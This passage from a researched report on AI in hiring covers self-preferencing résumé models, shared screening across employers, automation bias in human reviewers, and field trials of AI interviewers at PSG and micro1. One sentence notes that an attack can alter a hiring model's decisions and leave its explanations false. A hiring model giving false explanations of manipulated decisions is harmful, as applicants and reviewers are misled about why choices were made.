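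### Models that prefer machine-written résumés

Applicants also differ in whether they use a language model to write their résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools became common. Several models wrote a new opening summary for each résumé based on the rest of its text. A model then compared its own summary with the human one and picked the stronger.

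Bias here is the share of times the model chose its own text minus the share of times it chose the other text. A bias of 80% therefore means that the model chose its own text 90% of the time. After adjustment for writing quality, the bias against human-written summaries ranged from 67% to 82% for the main models tested.

In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the employer's model to write their résumé summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. A 10% chance, for example, would rise to about 12% to 16%. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting, so a payroll applicant who writes their own résumé might be at a disadvantage.

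The term "self-preference" may be misleading, however. GPT-4o strongly preferred its own summaries to human ones but had no consistent preference for them over other models' summaries, so it may favour the style of language models in general. DeepSeek-V3 did favour its own summaries over other models', with a bias of 69% against Llama's and 28% against GPT-4o's. For most applicants, using any language model probably mattered more than using the same one as the employer.

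The comparison also exaggerates how much writing style would matter in practice. The models received only the two summaries, without the work history or a job description, so they had little besides style to compare. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

Xu and colleagues used simple changes to cut the model's preference for its own writing over human writing by between 17% and 63%. They told the model to ignore who or what had written the text, or combined its vote with those of smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing. An employer could also have software extract the facts from every résumé into the same format before scoring, although extraction can introduce errors.

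### One screen for many employers

If one employer rejects an applicant by mistake, the applicant can apply elsewhere. This helps less if many employers use the same model, or models that make similar decisions.

Suppose five employers each reject 60% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five reject the same person is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they use identical screens, anyone who fails one fails them all, so all five reject the same 60% of applicants. Out of 1,000 people, that is 600 rejected everywhere instead of 78. Each employer rejects 600 people in both cases, so none could see the difference in its own records. If three share a screen and the other two decide independently, there are in effect three separate decisions, and the chance of being rejected by all five is 0.6³, or about 22%.

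Bone and colleagues measured how similar models' decisions are. They counted a candidate as systemically excluded if at least nine of the ten models would choose the other candidate more than half the time. If each model independently rejected half the candidates, about 1% of candidates would be systemically excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for the base models and 17.3% for the post-trained models.

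Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more after post-training about who was better qualified, which is what an employer would want, and not from race, gender or age. A candidate whom nine models reject may be the weaker of the two. But the models could all be making the same mistake, and the weaker candidate in one comparison may still be able to do the job.

Shared bias determined which groups were excluded more often. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. Across the eight combinations of race, gender and age, it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7%. Human employers also discriminate, but Bone and colleagues point out that the field experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters found large differences between companies, so an applicant might avoid the companies that discriminate most.

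Employers probably agree less than these models did, because they write their own job requirements, use different prompts and have different recruiters, while the experiment gave every model the same vacancy and the same two short profiles. Applicants also seldom apply for five identical jobs. The rate of exclusion across employers depends on how many employers share a model and how much each employer's settings change its decisions. An audit of the models alone cannot measure this.

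### From a clean audit to a live system

An employer's recruitment system may treat groups differently even if its model has passed a name audit, because the model is only one part of the system. Often, a retrieval step first selects résumés by comparing vectors, before the main model reads any. *Who Does the Giant Number Pile Like Best* traces most of the bias in its pipeline to this step. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) examined retrieval models, and Rozado summarises its results as favouring White-associated names and disadvantaging Black men. Testing only the chat model at the end of the pipeline would not detect bias against people whom the retrieval step had already excluded.

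An audit also covers only the prompt and decision interface it used. An employer that passes an audit in which résumés are scored separately, then switches to comparing them side by side, needs a new audit.

Paired résumés differ in only one detail, which is the method's main strength but also its main limitation, because groups in real applicant pools also differ in their schools, career breaks and ways of writing. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* reports that recent models had become less biased about explicit race and gender but were still substantially biased about educational background. The small models that Chen and Xiao tested were sensitive to presentation even when the qualifications stayed the same. If such preferences affect one group more than another, changing only the name on a résumé will not reveal the difference.

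*PopResume* (2026) tries to divide a gap in scores into a direct effect of group membership and indirect effects through the contents of the résumé. For accountants and auditors, GPT-4o-mini had a total gap of 0.12 points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This total included two indirect effects of about 1.1 and 1.2 points in opposite directions, one through job-relevant qualifications and the other through details that act as proxies for the group. The two effects nearly cancelled out in this set of résumés, but the same model could produce a visible gap with a different mix of applicants.

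## Experiments with human reviewers

Many employers have a person approve the software's recommendations, expecting that person to catch its errors and biases. This works only if the reviewer notices and overrules wrong recommendations without also overruling good ones.

It is unclear how common human review is. Two sources cite 2024 survey figures from the company Resume Builder that seem to conflict. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports that 21% of companies reject applicants without human review. SHRM, a professional body for HR staff, reports that 71% of business leaders said their organisation lets AI reject candidates without human oversight. The survey questions may have differed, for example in whether they asked about rejection at any stage or at every stage.

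Researchers can test reviewers by giving them faulty recommendations and comparing their choices with choices made without advice. Suppose 20 of 100 reviewers reject a qualified applicant after reading only her file, and 55 of 100 reject her when the software wrongly advises it. Automation bias would account for the extra 35 rejections, and the other 20 would have happened without the advice.

### Choosing candidates with biased advice

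Wilson and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on racial bias in hiring. They recruited US adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed 1,526 choices by 528 people.

In each round, a participant read a job description and five résumés, then had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, depending on the participant's group. These four were about equally qualified, according to 40 people who had rated their work histories beforehand. The fifth candidate was unqualified. A participant who did not pick him had to choose two men from one racial or ethnic group and one from the other, and the researchers recorded which got two places.

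Eight of the 16 occupations were high-paid, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-paid, such as housekeeper. Names and memberships, such as a post in an Asian student union, signalled race.

The researchers simulated the recommendations instead of using a language model, so that they could control the bias. Participants first chose without advice, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased recommendations in random order. The moderate rates of bias came from three real retrieval models, which had favoured White men for both types of job. Some participants saw this bias reversed. Under severe bias, the simulated software recommended both men from one group and neither from the other.

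The table shows how often the software's advice favoured White men and how often participants gave them two of the three places.

| Advice | High-paid jobs: software | High-paid jobs: people | Low-paid jobs: software | Low-paid jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
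| Moderate bias against White men | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
| Severe bias against White men | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

When the software was moderately biased, participants' choices did not differ significantly from its recommendations. When it was severely biased, they resisted a little but still followed it about 90% of the time for high-paid jobs and 85% for low-paid ones. They followed it whichever racial group it favored, so their own racial preferences cannot explain the result.

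Wilson and Caliskan (2025), in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, conclude that people cannot adequately identify and correct such bias, and that rules requiring a person in the process are not enough. The experiment supports this for choices between equally qualified candidates. In those choices, though, following the software does not lower the quality of the hire, and a participant with no reason to prefer either man might reasonably use its advice to break the tie. The experiment did not test whether people would follow a recommendation to choose a weak candidate over a strong one, because the software never recommended the unqualified man. Participants still picked him in 345 of the original 2,300 rounds (15%), and the researchers excluded those rounds as failures of attention.

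A moderate bias is also almost impossible to see in a single decision, where advice that favours White men 74% of the time looks much like neutral advice. Each participant saw only one set of moderately biased recommendations. A recruiter handles more cases, but would have to keep a tally by race to notice the pattern. An employer can detect it far more easily by calculating impact ratios from its records.

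#### Doubting the software and following it anyway

Participants who called the recommendations poor were still influenced by them. When severely biased advice favoured non-White men for high-paid jobs, these participants were 44.6 percentage points less likely to favour White men than they were without advice.

Among people who said the advice had not mattered to them, severe bias in line with racial stereotypes changed choices by about 4 points on average, while severe bias against stereotypes changed them by about 49. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the stereotypical bias was more obvious and therefore easier to resist. This analysis was exploratory and needs to be replicated, but it gives employers a reason not to rely on reviewers' own accounts of how independent they are.

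#### Taking an implicit-association test first

Half the participants took an implicit-association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. In the test, people sort words and pictures quickly by pressing keys. Sorting faster when White faces share a key with high-status words is scored as an unconscious association between the two. Some employers use such tests in bias training.

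Participants who took the test first were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic men for high-paid jobs. In the comparison with Asian men, the main change was that preference for Asian men in low-paid jobs fell by 12.6%. The University of Washington's news article on the experiment reports that bias dropped 13%, which overstates the certainty of the result. The test's timing had a significant overall effect on how choices differed between high- and low-paid jobs, but no comparison between individual groups was significant.

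The test also seems to have influenced stereotyping in general rather than reliance on the software. Wilson and colleagues report no significant interaction between the test's timing and the type of advice. Participants' scores did not predict their choices, so a simple reminder about stereotypes might work just as well. An employer should not treat the test as protection against a biased screening model.

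#### How far the results apply to recruiters

The participants were not making real hiring decisions. They had no colleagues to answer to and no legal responsibility, and they would not have to work with the people they chose. Professional accountability might make recruiters more careful, but it might also make them more deferential to the software if they have to write a justification only when they overrule it.

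Most participants had little or no hiring experience, although those with more experience were not detectably better at resisting the software's advice. The software also gave recommendations without reasons, so participants had no claims to check. A recruiter who saw a false claim about a candidate could check it against the résumé.

### Experiments with professionals

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran the best test of professional reviewers so far, with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a fair system or a discriminatory one. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

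The EU Policy Lab (2024), a European Commission team, reported that the professionals largely ignored the advice, unlike the participants in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. But reviewers who ignore good and bad advice equally are no better at filtering out bias than reviewers who accept everything. For example, reviewers who follow 30% of all recommendations, good or bad, would block 70% of the discriminatory ones, but they would also discard 70% of the fair ones and rely on their own judgment, which may be biased too. The EU Policy Lab (2025) later said that the fair system reduced gender bias but did not eliminate it.

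*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) summarises two older experiments which also show that recruiters' reliance on software varies. In the first, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua (2022) gave recruiters advice from higher- or lower-quality AI. Experienced recruiters benefited from the lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced ones with the higher-quality AI. Dell'Acqua uses the term "falling asleep at the wheel" for people putting in less effort when they expect the software to be right. In the second, Alain Lacroux and Christelle Martin-Lacroux (2022) found that recruiters trusted recommendations from a human expert more than those from AI. Their trust in the AI also depended on personality traits such as self-confidence.

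Dell'Acqua's result is a problem for employers that upgrade their software, because a better model makes fewer mistakes but its reviewers may catch a smaller share of them. If a model's error rate falls from 10% to 4% while the share of errors that reviewers catch falls from 60% to 10%, the rate of uncaught errors falls only from 4% to 3.6%.

Advice can also make reviewers fairer. *From bias to balance* (Recouvreur, 2026) describes a study of HR professionals in which AI designed to promote inclusion reduced discrimination against disabled candidates. This agrees with Wilson and colleagues' finding that people follow advice in either direction. If reviewers tend to adopt the software's preferences, correcting the software will do more good than adding another reviewer.

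### Recruiters who do their own searching

Kaya and Bogers found a more favourable result at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal and recruitment agency. They used records of 58,765 jobs that recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each job, software recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could check these recommendations and then search the database, or skip them and only search. Recruiters contacted about 23 people per job.

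The researchers measured gender bias by comparing women's selection rate with men's, as in an impact ratio, counting everyone whose CV was searchable that month. They inferred gender from the first name when the database didn't record it.

| Group of candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Software's top recommendations, all jobs | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.813 |
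| Contacted by recruiters who checked the recommendations | 0.854 |
| – from the recommended list | 0.791 |
| – from the recruiter's later searches | 0.876 |

The first row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted as many people from the top of each list as the recruiter actually contacted. The recruiters' selections were closer to equal than the software's, and those of recruiters who used both methods were the closest. Kaya and Bogers conclude that the combination is "more than the sum of its parts".

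The evidence that recruiters improved on the software is fairly strong, because both ratios come from the same jobs. In the 37,070 jobs where recruiters checked the list, the ratio was 0.710 for the software's top recommendations and 0.791 for the people recruiters contacted from the list.

Whether checking the list improved the recruiters' choices is less certain. The comparison is between 0.813 and 0.854, but recruiters chose the method for each job themselves instead of being assigned one at random, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. The checked and skipped jobs seem to have differed, because the ratio for the software's own recommendations was 0.710 in the checked jobs and 0.699 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 in the skipped ones. This gap of about 0.03 is most of the 0.041 difference that Kaya and Bogers attribute to the combination.

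The ratio for later searches could also be high because the recommended list contains many of the most suitable men. A recruiter who has already contacted them would find proportionally more women in the rest of the database. The recruiters probably weren't correcting the gender balance directly, since Jobindex hides names, photos and gender in its search results.

None of the ratios fully accounts for qualifications. If Jobindex handles more vacancies for electricians than for nurses, men will get more contacts overall even if recruiters treat both sexes alike. But gaps also appeared within occupations, and women were over-represented among the people contacted in only 13 of 87 job categories. The study did not follow candidates after contact, so it does not show who got a job or whether the selections were good.

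The Danish recruiters read CVs, ran their own searches and assembled a list, using the software's suggestions as one source. Participants in the American experiment had four minutes and a recommendation beside each name. The amount of independent work may explain why the results differed, but no experiment has varied it while keeping everything else the same.

### Eighteen seconds per file

If an employer receives 1,000 applications and a reviewer needs three minutes to check each one carefully, the work takes 50 hours. A reviewer with five hours has 18 seconds per application.

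Three minutes per file is an assumption, and recruiters often spend much less even without AI. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) cites a study of software engineering jobs in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on each résumé. At that speed, 1,000 files would take about 8.6 hours, and the reviewer has only five. Wilson and colleagues gave participants about a minute for each qualified candidate, and they still adopted the software's bias.

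In 18 seconds, a reviewer can read a score and a short summary and click a button, but she does not have time to compare the summary with the résumé. The decision cannot proceed without her approval, but giving that approval is not enough to count as a review. To review the decision, she has to form a judgment from the evidence, and her judgment has to be able to change the result.

If reviewers accept 99% of the software's recommendations, an employer's records may not show whether the software is very good or nobody is checking. To find out, the employer can add test files with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also record how long each file stays open and whether the reviewer opened the original résumé, although an open file does not prove that anyone read it.

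Besides time, a reviewer needs the original application and the job requirements, as well as the software's account of them. Takano's checkpoint left many fabrications in place even with a complete list of true claims. The reviewer also needs to know the job she is assessing and the mistakes the software usually makes. To assess Rosa, for example, she would have to know that running a furniture maker's payroll is relevant experience for a hospital. She also needs the authority to overrule the software without being penalized. If her manager measures her by files closed per hour, the time she spends on each disagreement counts against her.

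### Three designs for better review

Employers could change what reviewers see and when they see it. As of December 2026, no published randomised experiment in hiring appears to have tested any of the three designs below against ordinary approval. Zhao and Wei require at least a randomised study of the interface as evidence that human review makes a system safe. The study must compare reviewers with a blind baseline, measure automation bias and give reviewers authority to override.

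#### Rating before seeing the score

In a blind first rating, the reviewer reads the application and records her judgment before the software shows its score. If the two differ, she or a colleague reviews the application again. The score can't influence her first judgment, and the employer gets a record of how often reviewers' independent judgments differ from the software's scores.

Blind rating is slow because the reviewer has to read every file as if there were no software. Reading 1,000 applications would again take 50 hours. An employer could instead use blind ratings for a random sample, to measure the software's errors and how much reviewers rely on it.

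#### Showing the evidence first

Another design lists each job requirement beside the relevant résumé passage and shows the score only afterwards. For Rosa, the reviewer would see "payroll experience" next to the line about wages for 60 people, and could check this much faster than a whole résumé. A fabricated claim would have no passage to support it.

But the software still selects the passages, so if it overlooked the line about wages, the reviewer would see an empty space beside "payroll experience" and might conclude that Rosa had none. The display helps reviewers catch invented qualifications more than missed ones, unless they search the original document whenever a requirement has no evidence.

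Written explanations are a weaker substitute. Wilson and colleagues cite experiments in other fields where explanations sometimes reduced reliance on wrong advice, depending on the type of explanation and the difficulty of the task. Roy and colleagues found that a hiring model's explanations can be false when an attack has changed its decisions.

#### Sending only uncertain cases to people

The third design is selective deferral, in which the software handles clear cases and passes the others to a person. Zhao and Wei suggest that a system should recommend a candidate only when it has enough evidence and the candidates are clearly different. Otherwise it should ask for a missing fact, show a tie or defer to a person. One sign of uncertainty could be that two summaries of the same résumé disagree, which Nghiem and colleagues recommend checking.

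The time budget is more realistic if the software marks the applications it is uncertain about. At three minutes each, a reviewer can read 100 files in five hours. If the software marks 70 of 1,000 applications, she can read them all properly and still have time for 30 others.

The software may be wrong about applications it considers clear. If it makes mistakes on 5% of these 930 applications, or about 47, a random sample of 30 would contain between one and two of the mistakes on average, with a 21% chance of containing none. Checking the sample can alert the employer to a problem, but nearly all the affected applicants would still get the wrong result unless the employer then rechecked the whole group. The sample also has to include rejected applicants, not just the shortlist.

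Adding a human reviewer can make decisions worse. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment outside hiring by Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova, in which the option to intervene made people more willing to use an automated system but reduced its accuracy. Employers should therefore evaluate reviewers' changes as well as the software's recommendations.

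### How applicants react to human review

Lingjun Zhou, Jinsong Li and Jie Cao (2026) found in two studies, described by Zhao and Wei, that rejected applicants reacted better to an organisation when a human manager reviewed the AI's rejection. Zhao and Wei point out that this does not show that the reviewed decisions were more accurate or fairer. To test that, researchers would need cases with a known right answer, or later evidence of how well people did in the job.

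Wang and colleagues measured how much job seekers care about human involvement compared with accuracy. They showed 1,919 US job seekers eight pairs of hypothetical hiring systems and asked which system in each pair they would rather be evaluated by. The systems varied randomly in who made the decision, how many qualified applicants they wrongly rejected, and whether they offered features such as an appeal to a person.

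| Change to the system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| A human makes the final decision | 27.2 points |
| Human re-review after rejection | 15.6 points |
| Option of human evaluation from the start | 12.9 points |
| Explanation of the decision | 12.8 points |
| Independent bias audit | 6.8 points |

Job seekers valued human involvement about as much as 20 fewer wrongful rejections per 100 qualified applicants. The value they placed on an appeal barely changed as wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, although it should have increased if they saw appeals only as a way to correct mistakes. They may see an appeal as a sign of respect, but they may also have doubted that appeals work in a system with many errors. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, and its appeals required no time or effort from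 the applicant.

In *Rejected by an AI?*, Malin, Fleiß and colleagues (2025) presented 921 participants with hiring scenarios and found that explanations made both the process and its outcome seem fairer. However, applicants usually cannot check whether an explanation is true.

The experiment by Wang and colleagues also compared two kinds of human involvement. In the first, the AI makes suggestions and a person decides on every application. In the second, the AI screens applicants and a person decides only among those who pass. Job seekers preferred the first by only 3 percentage points, although under the second, no person would see Rosa's application if the AI screened her out. The descriptions left out how carefully the person checks each application, so an employer whose reviewer spends 18 seconds on each file could truthfully use the more popular description.

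## Field trials and data from live hiring

In most experiments with reviewers, nobody is hired, so researchers can't find out whether the reviewers chose well. Field trials randomly assign real applicants to different procedures and track their outcomes. The largest trial of an AI interviewer took place at PSG Global Solutions, which recruits customer service staff in the Philippines for American and European businesses.

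### An AI interviewer and a human decision

PSG received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible applications to three groups. They assigned 40,103 applicants to an interview with an AI voice agent and 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and let the other 13,396 choose between the two. The main comparison covers the 53,660 applications in the first two groups.

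The AI interviewed applicants by phone using the same guide as the recruiters, which covered up to 14 topics and allowed follow-up questions. It told applicants at the start that it was an AI and that a person would make the decision. Applicants who completed the interview then took a language and analytical test. A recruiter reviewed the recording, the transcript and the test results, scored the interview from 1 to 3, and decided whether to make an offer. The AI did not evaluate applicants or decide whom to hire, so the trial is not evidence about automated selection.

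| Outcome | AI interviewer | Human interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73% | 8.70% | +12% |
| Started the job | 6.62% | 5.63% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42% | 4.62% | +17% |

Per 10,000 applicants, the AI interviews led to about 103 more offers and 80 more people still in the job a month later. Each of the three differences is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhao and Wei, who use the 2026 version of the paper, give 18% for retention as well.

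AI interviews put more people into jobs, and those people stayed at the same rate as people interviewed by humans. Among those who started work, 82% in both groups were still employed after a month (2,172 of 2,653 and 626 of 763). Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, an article from Jabarian's university, reports that among people who accepted an offer and started work, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to stay for 30 days. The 6% actually applies to everyone who accepted an offer, including those who never started.

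#### Possible reasons for the extra offers

PSG's recruiters had not expected this result. In a survey, 61% predicted that AI interviews would be of lower quality, and only 15% predicted more offers.

Jabarian and Henkel think the AI collected more of the information that recruiters need. It covered an average of 6.8 topics per interview, compared with 5.5 for the recruiters, and applicants' answers to the AI had more of the features that predicted an offer in human interviews.

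The transcripts also suggest a simpler explanation. Recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant failed some requirement, such as living close enough to the workplace, while only about 7% of the AI interviews ended this way. Some applicants whose interviews a recruiter would have cut short may have finished the AI interview, taken the test and turned out to be employable.

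The evaluation also differed, because recruiters scored their own interviews from having conducted them and the AI's from recordings, and they knew which was which. They gave the AI interviews slightly higher scores, 2.01 against 1.90 on average, but relied less on those scores. A score one standard deviation higher raised the chance of an offer by about 10 percentage points when a recruiter had conducted the interview and by about 7 points when the AI had. The trial establishes that the whole procedure produced more hires, but not how much each part contributed.

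Hiring took longer with the AI. Among successful remote applicants, the median time from application to interview fell from 0.51 to 0.32 days, but the time from interview to offer rose from 2.6 to 6.7 days because recruiters took longer to review interviews they had not conducted. The whole process took a median of 22 days with the AI and 19 without it. An employer under pressure to remove this delay might cut the human review, which the trial kept in place.

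#### Crashes, refusals and choices

The AI system failed in 7% of its interviews, and in another 5% the applicant refused to continue with an AI. Together these make up about one interview in eight, a rate that cannot be calculated from individual complaints. The comparison of job offers includes everyone assigned to the AI, even these applicants, so the 12% increase already accounts for offers lost through the failures. An average cannot show whether the failures were more common among people with particular accents or speech impairments.

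Of the applicants who were offered a choice of interviewer and made one, 78% picked the AI. This is weaker evidence of a preference than it seems, because the AI could hold the interview at any time, including immediately, and because it called applicants who had not answered the invitation, explained how it worked and then offered them the choice.

Applicants who chose the AI did a little worse on the tests, with an average language score of 3.14 out of 6, against 3.37 for those who chose a person. A recruiter who noticed this might treat the choice as a bad sign. This was possible at PSG's walk-in sites, where recruiters asked applicants which interviewer they wanted.

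In a survey, applicants from both groups were about equally willing to recommend the company, though applicants found the AI less natural to talk to. Reports of gender discrimination were less common with the AI (3.3% against 6.0%). Only 14% of the applicants invited to take the survey completed it, and people who had hung up on the AI may have been especially unlikely to complete it.

#### After the hire

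In the newer version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report no decline in the productivity of the people hired. Zhao and Wei add that the productivity records cover only some of the workers, and that the workers covered differ by measure. Finding no difference among these workers is reassuring about the extra hires, but it does not test how well the AI interview predicts performance, because nobody can observe how the rejected applicants would have done.

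The jobs were entry-level, with short structured interviews and a constant need for new staff. According to Chicago Booth, Jabarian says voice AI is probably best suited to high-volume, structured roles. A hospital hiring one payroll specialist, by contrast, must choose between qualified people instead of hiring everyone above a threshold. PSG had no part in the analysis, though Jabarian accepted an unpaid advisory post there after the study ended.

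### Interview reports that shape the shortlist

An AI interviewer has more influence if it also rates the applicant. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with such a system at micro1, a recruitment platform where two of the researchers work. The AI interviews each applicant for 30 to 40 minutes, sets a short coding task, rates each skill on a four-level scale and writes a report with an overall score. A recruiter then makes a shortlist, and a hiring manager interviews the finalists without seeing the report or knowing how they were selected.

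The first experiment isolated the value of the AI report. Of 4,323 applicants for four kinds of technical job, 1,108 completed the AI interview. The researchers randomly assigned these applicants either to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a keyword-based score or to recruiters who also saw the report.

The second experiment tested the whole procedure on 34,493 applicants for a junior front-end engineering job. The platform asked 25,536 of them to take the AI interview and sent the other 8,957 directly to recruiters. Each group supplied 35 finalists.

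| Share of finalists who passed the last interview | Without AI interview report | With AI interview report | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 140 finalists | 29% | 46% | 17.5 points (8.5) |
| Second experiment, 70 finalists | 34% | 54% | 20.0 points (11.8) |

These figures count finalists who did not turn up as having failed. Both differences are large but rest on few people. In the second experiment, 19 finalists passed with the AI procedure and 12 without it, a difference of seven people that chance could plausibly produce (p = 0.15). The result becomes statistically significant after adjustment for the candidates' characteristics. In the first experiment, the standard error is compatible with a true gain of about 1 to 34 points.

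Part of the gain in the second experiment may also come from the difference in group size. Recruiters filled the same number of places from each group, but the AI group had nearly three times as many applicants, and the best 35 applicants from a larger group tend to be better. Aka and colleagues found that this alone produced a difference of 4.5 points in one simulation and none in another.

The keyword score, the alternative to the AI report, was also weak. Keyword scores bunch together near the top, and in the second experiment each group had more than 35 applicants with a perfect score, so the score could not fill a shortlist without ties. Recruiters with the AI report chose people with lower keyword scores but stronger demonstrated skills. The experiments support adding the report to a keyword score, but unlike PSG's trial, they did not compare the report with a human phone interview.

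#### Skills on paper and skills in the interview

In the second experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but received the AI's lowest rating for it, "Not Familiar". Aka and colleagues call this misreporting. A senior developer from outside the company, who did not know the AI's ratings, checked 60 transcripts for three skills each and agreed with the AI in 173 of 180 cases. In the other seven, the AI credited the candidate with a skill that the developer saw no sign of.

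This is good evidence that the AI assessed the transcripts much as an expert would, but weaker evidence that the 21% had lied, because the developer judged the same interviews. If a capable applicant froze, or the software transcribed her answers incorrectly, both the AI and the developer could rate her as lacking the skill.

The report was most useful for junior candidates, whose résumés contain the least information. Aka and colleagues used micro1's past records to predict who would pass the final interview. Adding the AI ratings improved the predictions from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior jobs and from 0.78 to 0.86 for other jobs, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The records cover only people who had already got past a recruiter, so they do not show how well the ratings would work on all applicants.

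Neither experiment tracked finalists after they were hired. Passing a hiring manager's interview is a closer proxy for good job performance than a high résumé score, but hiring managers also make mistakes.

### The three-quarters who never finished

In the second experiment, 19,133 (75%) of the 25,536 applicants asked to take the AI interview did not complete it. Recruiters could still shortlist them but in practice ignored them. The interview requirement removed far more applicants than any later step did, without a model rating them or a recruiter deciding against them.

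Dropout affects how the pass rates can be interpreted. The first experiment randomised only people who had completed the interview, so its result does not apply to the other 3,215 applicants. The second still counted dropouts as part of the AI group, but its main result covers only the 35 finalists.

A high pass rate among finalists can hide the loss of many suitable applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of them could do the job, and the employer needs ten finalists. A quarter of the suitable applicants and a quarter of the unsuitable ones complete the interview, leaving 250 people, of whom 50 could do the job. If the employer uses the interview results to pick ten of those 50, every finalist is suitable. The finalists' results don't show that another 150 suitable applicants never completed the interview.

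PSG's trial handled this problem better because it divided the number of offers by the total number of applicants assigned to each interviewer. It also required less effort from applicants. A typical AI interview lasted under ten minutes, and the alternative was another interview, whereas at micro1 the alternative was to upload a résumé and wait.

#### Who gives up?

At micro1, experience, education, gender and résumé score together explained less than 1% of the variation in who finished the interview. Women dropped out more often than men, by about 1.5 percentage points. If 25.5% of men and 24% of women complete an interview, the impact ratio for women at this step is about 0.94, well above the four-fifths threshold. But the ratios from each stage multiply, so gaps against women at later stages would lower the overall ratio further.

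Aka and colleagues suspect that applicants who dropped out differed from those who finished mainly in motivation. They looked up a selection of applicants on LinkedIn five months later and found that 16.0% of the dropouts listed a new job, compared with 21.1% of those who had completed the AI interview and failed it. Neither group got this job, so those who finished may have been searching harder.

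Other explanations are possible. Someone content in a good job may not want to spend 40 minutes with a machine for a vacancy she is only curious about. She would not list a new job five months later either, but an employer might badly want to hire her. People who keep their LinkedIn profiles up to date may also be more willing to complete online tasks.

*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) reports more harmful results from a second field experiment, which tested interviews in which applicants submit answers online, without meeting anyone, for an AI to assess. According to Aka and colleagues, the experiment randomised about 3,000 applicants for US technology jobs, and requiring such an interview cut the number who continued by about 53%. The most qualified applicants and women were the most likely to be put off.

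At micro1, by contrast, applicants' predicted chance of passing the AI interview was not clearly related to whether they dropped out, after controlling for other characteristics. The prediction came from a model trained on people who had finished the interview, so it cannot show whether the strongest applicants leave for reasons that do not appear in their résumés. The two experiments also differ in countries, jobs and type of interview, so neither establishes what another employer would find.

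To learn whether applicants who drop out of the interview are weaker than those who finish, an employer could invite a random sample of the dropouts to a short conversation with a recruiter. If they pass at the same rate as the people who finished, the interview is reducing the number of candidates but not their average quality.

Aka and colleagues calculate that the roughly 6,400 people who completed the interview spent 4,170 hours on it. Recruiters' work fell from an estimated 160 hours to 82, so applicants spent about 53 hours for each hour the company saved. The recruiters' hours come from a model of how they normally screen, not from timesheets.

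### Seventeen months at Jobindex

Randomised trials are short, and people may behave differently once a tool has become routine. Jobindex, the Danish job portal whose recruiters chose more equally between men and women than its software did, has published data on much longer use. Kaya and Bogers first studied 17 months of its recommendations, covering 41,390 jobs. The software predicts how well a CV matches a job advertisement. It does not hold conversations or choose its own steps, so the results are about recruiters who receive recommendations, not about agent teams.

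NERDS, the researchers' group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that ingrained habits and a lack of trust in AI slowed adoption at first, but that combining the two ways of searching became more promising over time. In the later 27-month dataset that Kaya and Bogers used to study gender bias, recruiters checked the recommendations for 63% of jobs. A deployed product may therefore play no part in more than a third of an employer's cases. To learn whether the software affected a particular applicant, someone would need to know what the recruiter did on that job.

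In the later data, when recruiters checked the recommendations, women's selection rate was 0.73 times men's among the CVs they saw in the results, 0.78 among those they opened, and 0.85 among those they contacted. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters choose more fairly when they pay closer attention. The pattern fits that explanation, but nobody randomly assigned recruiters to spend more time, and the candidates who remain after each step differ in other ways.

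Jobindex did not retrain the software during those 27 months. The software's preference for men may have come from older data, collected when recruiters could still see names and photos, which Jobindex removed in 2021. An employer can therefore hide such details from recruiters and still use a model trained on choices recruiters made when the details were visible.

Jobindex does not know whom its clients hired, so the closest it has to a hiring outcome is the contacted person's reply. Of about 1.35 million contacts in the later dataset, 15% received a positive reply, 14% a negative one and 71% no reply. A positive reply means that the candidate liked the suggestion. It does not show that the employer wanted the candidate or that the candidate was the best person in the database.

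### An audit of every stage

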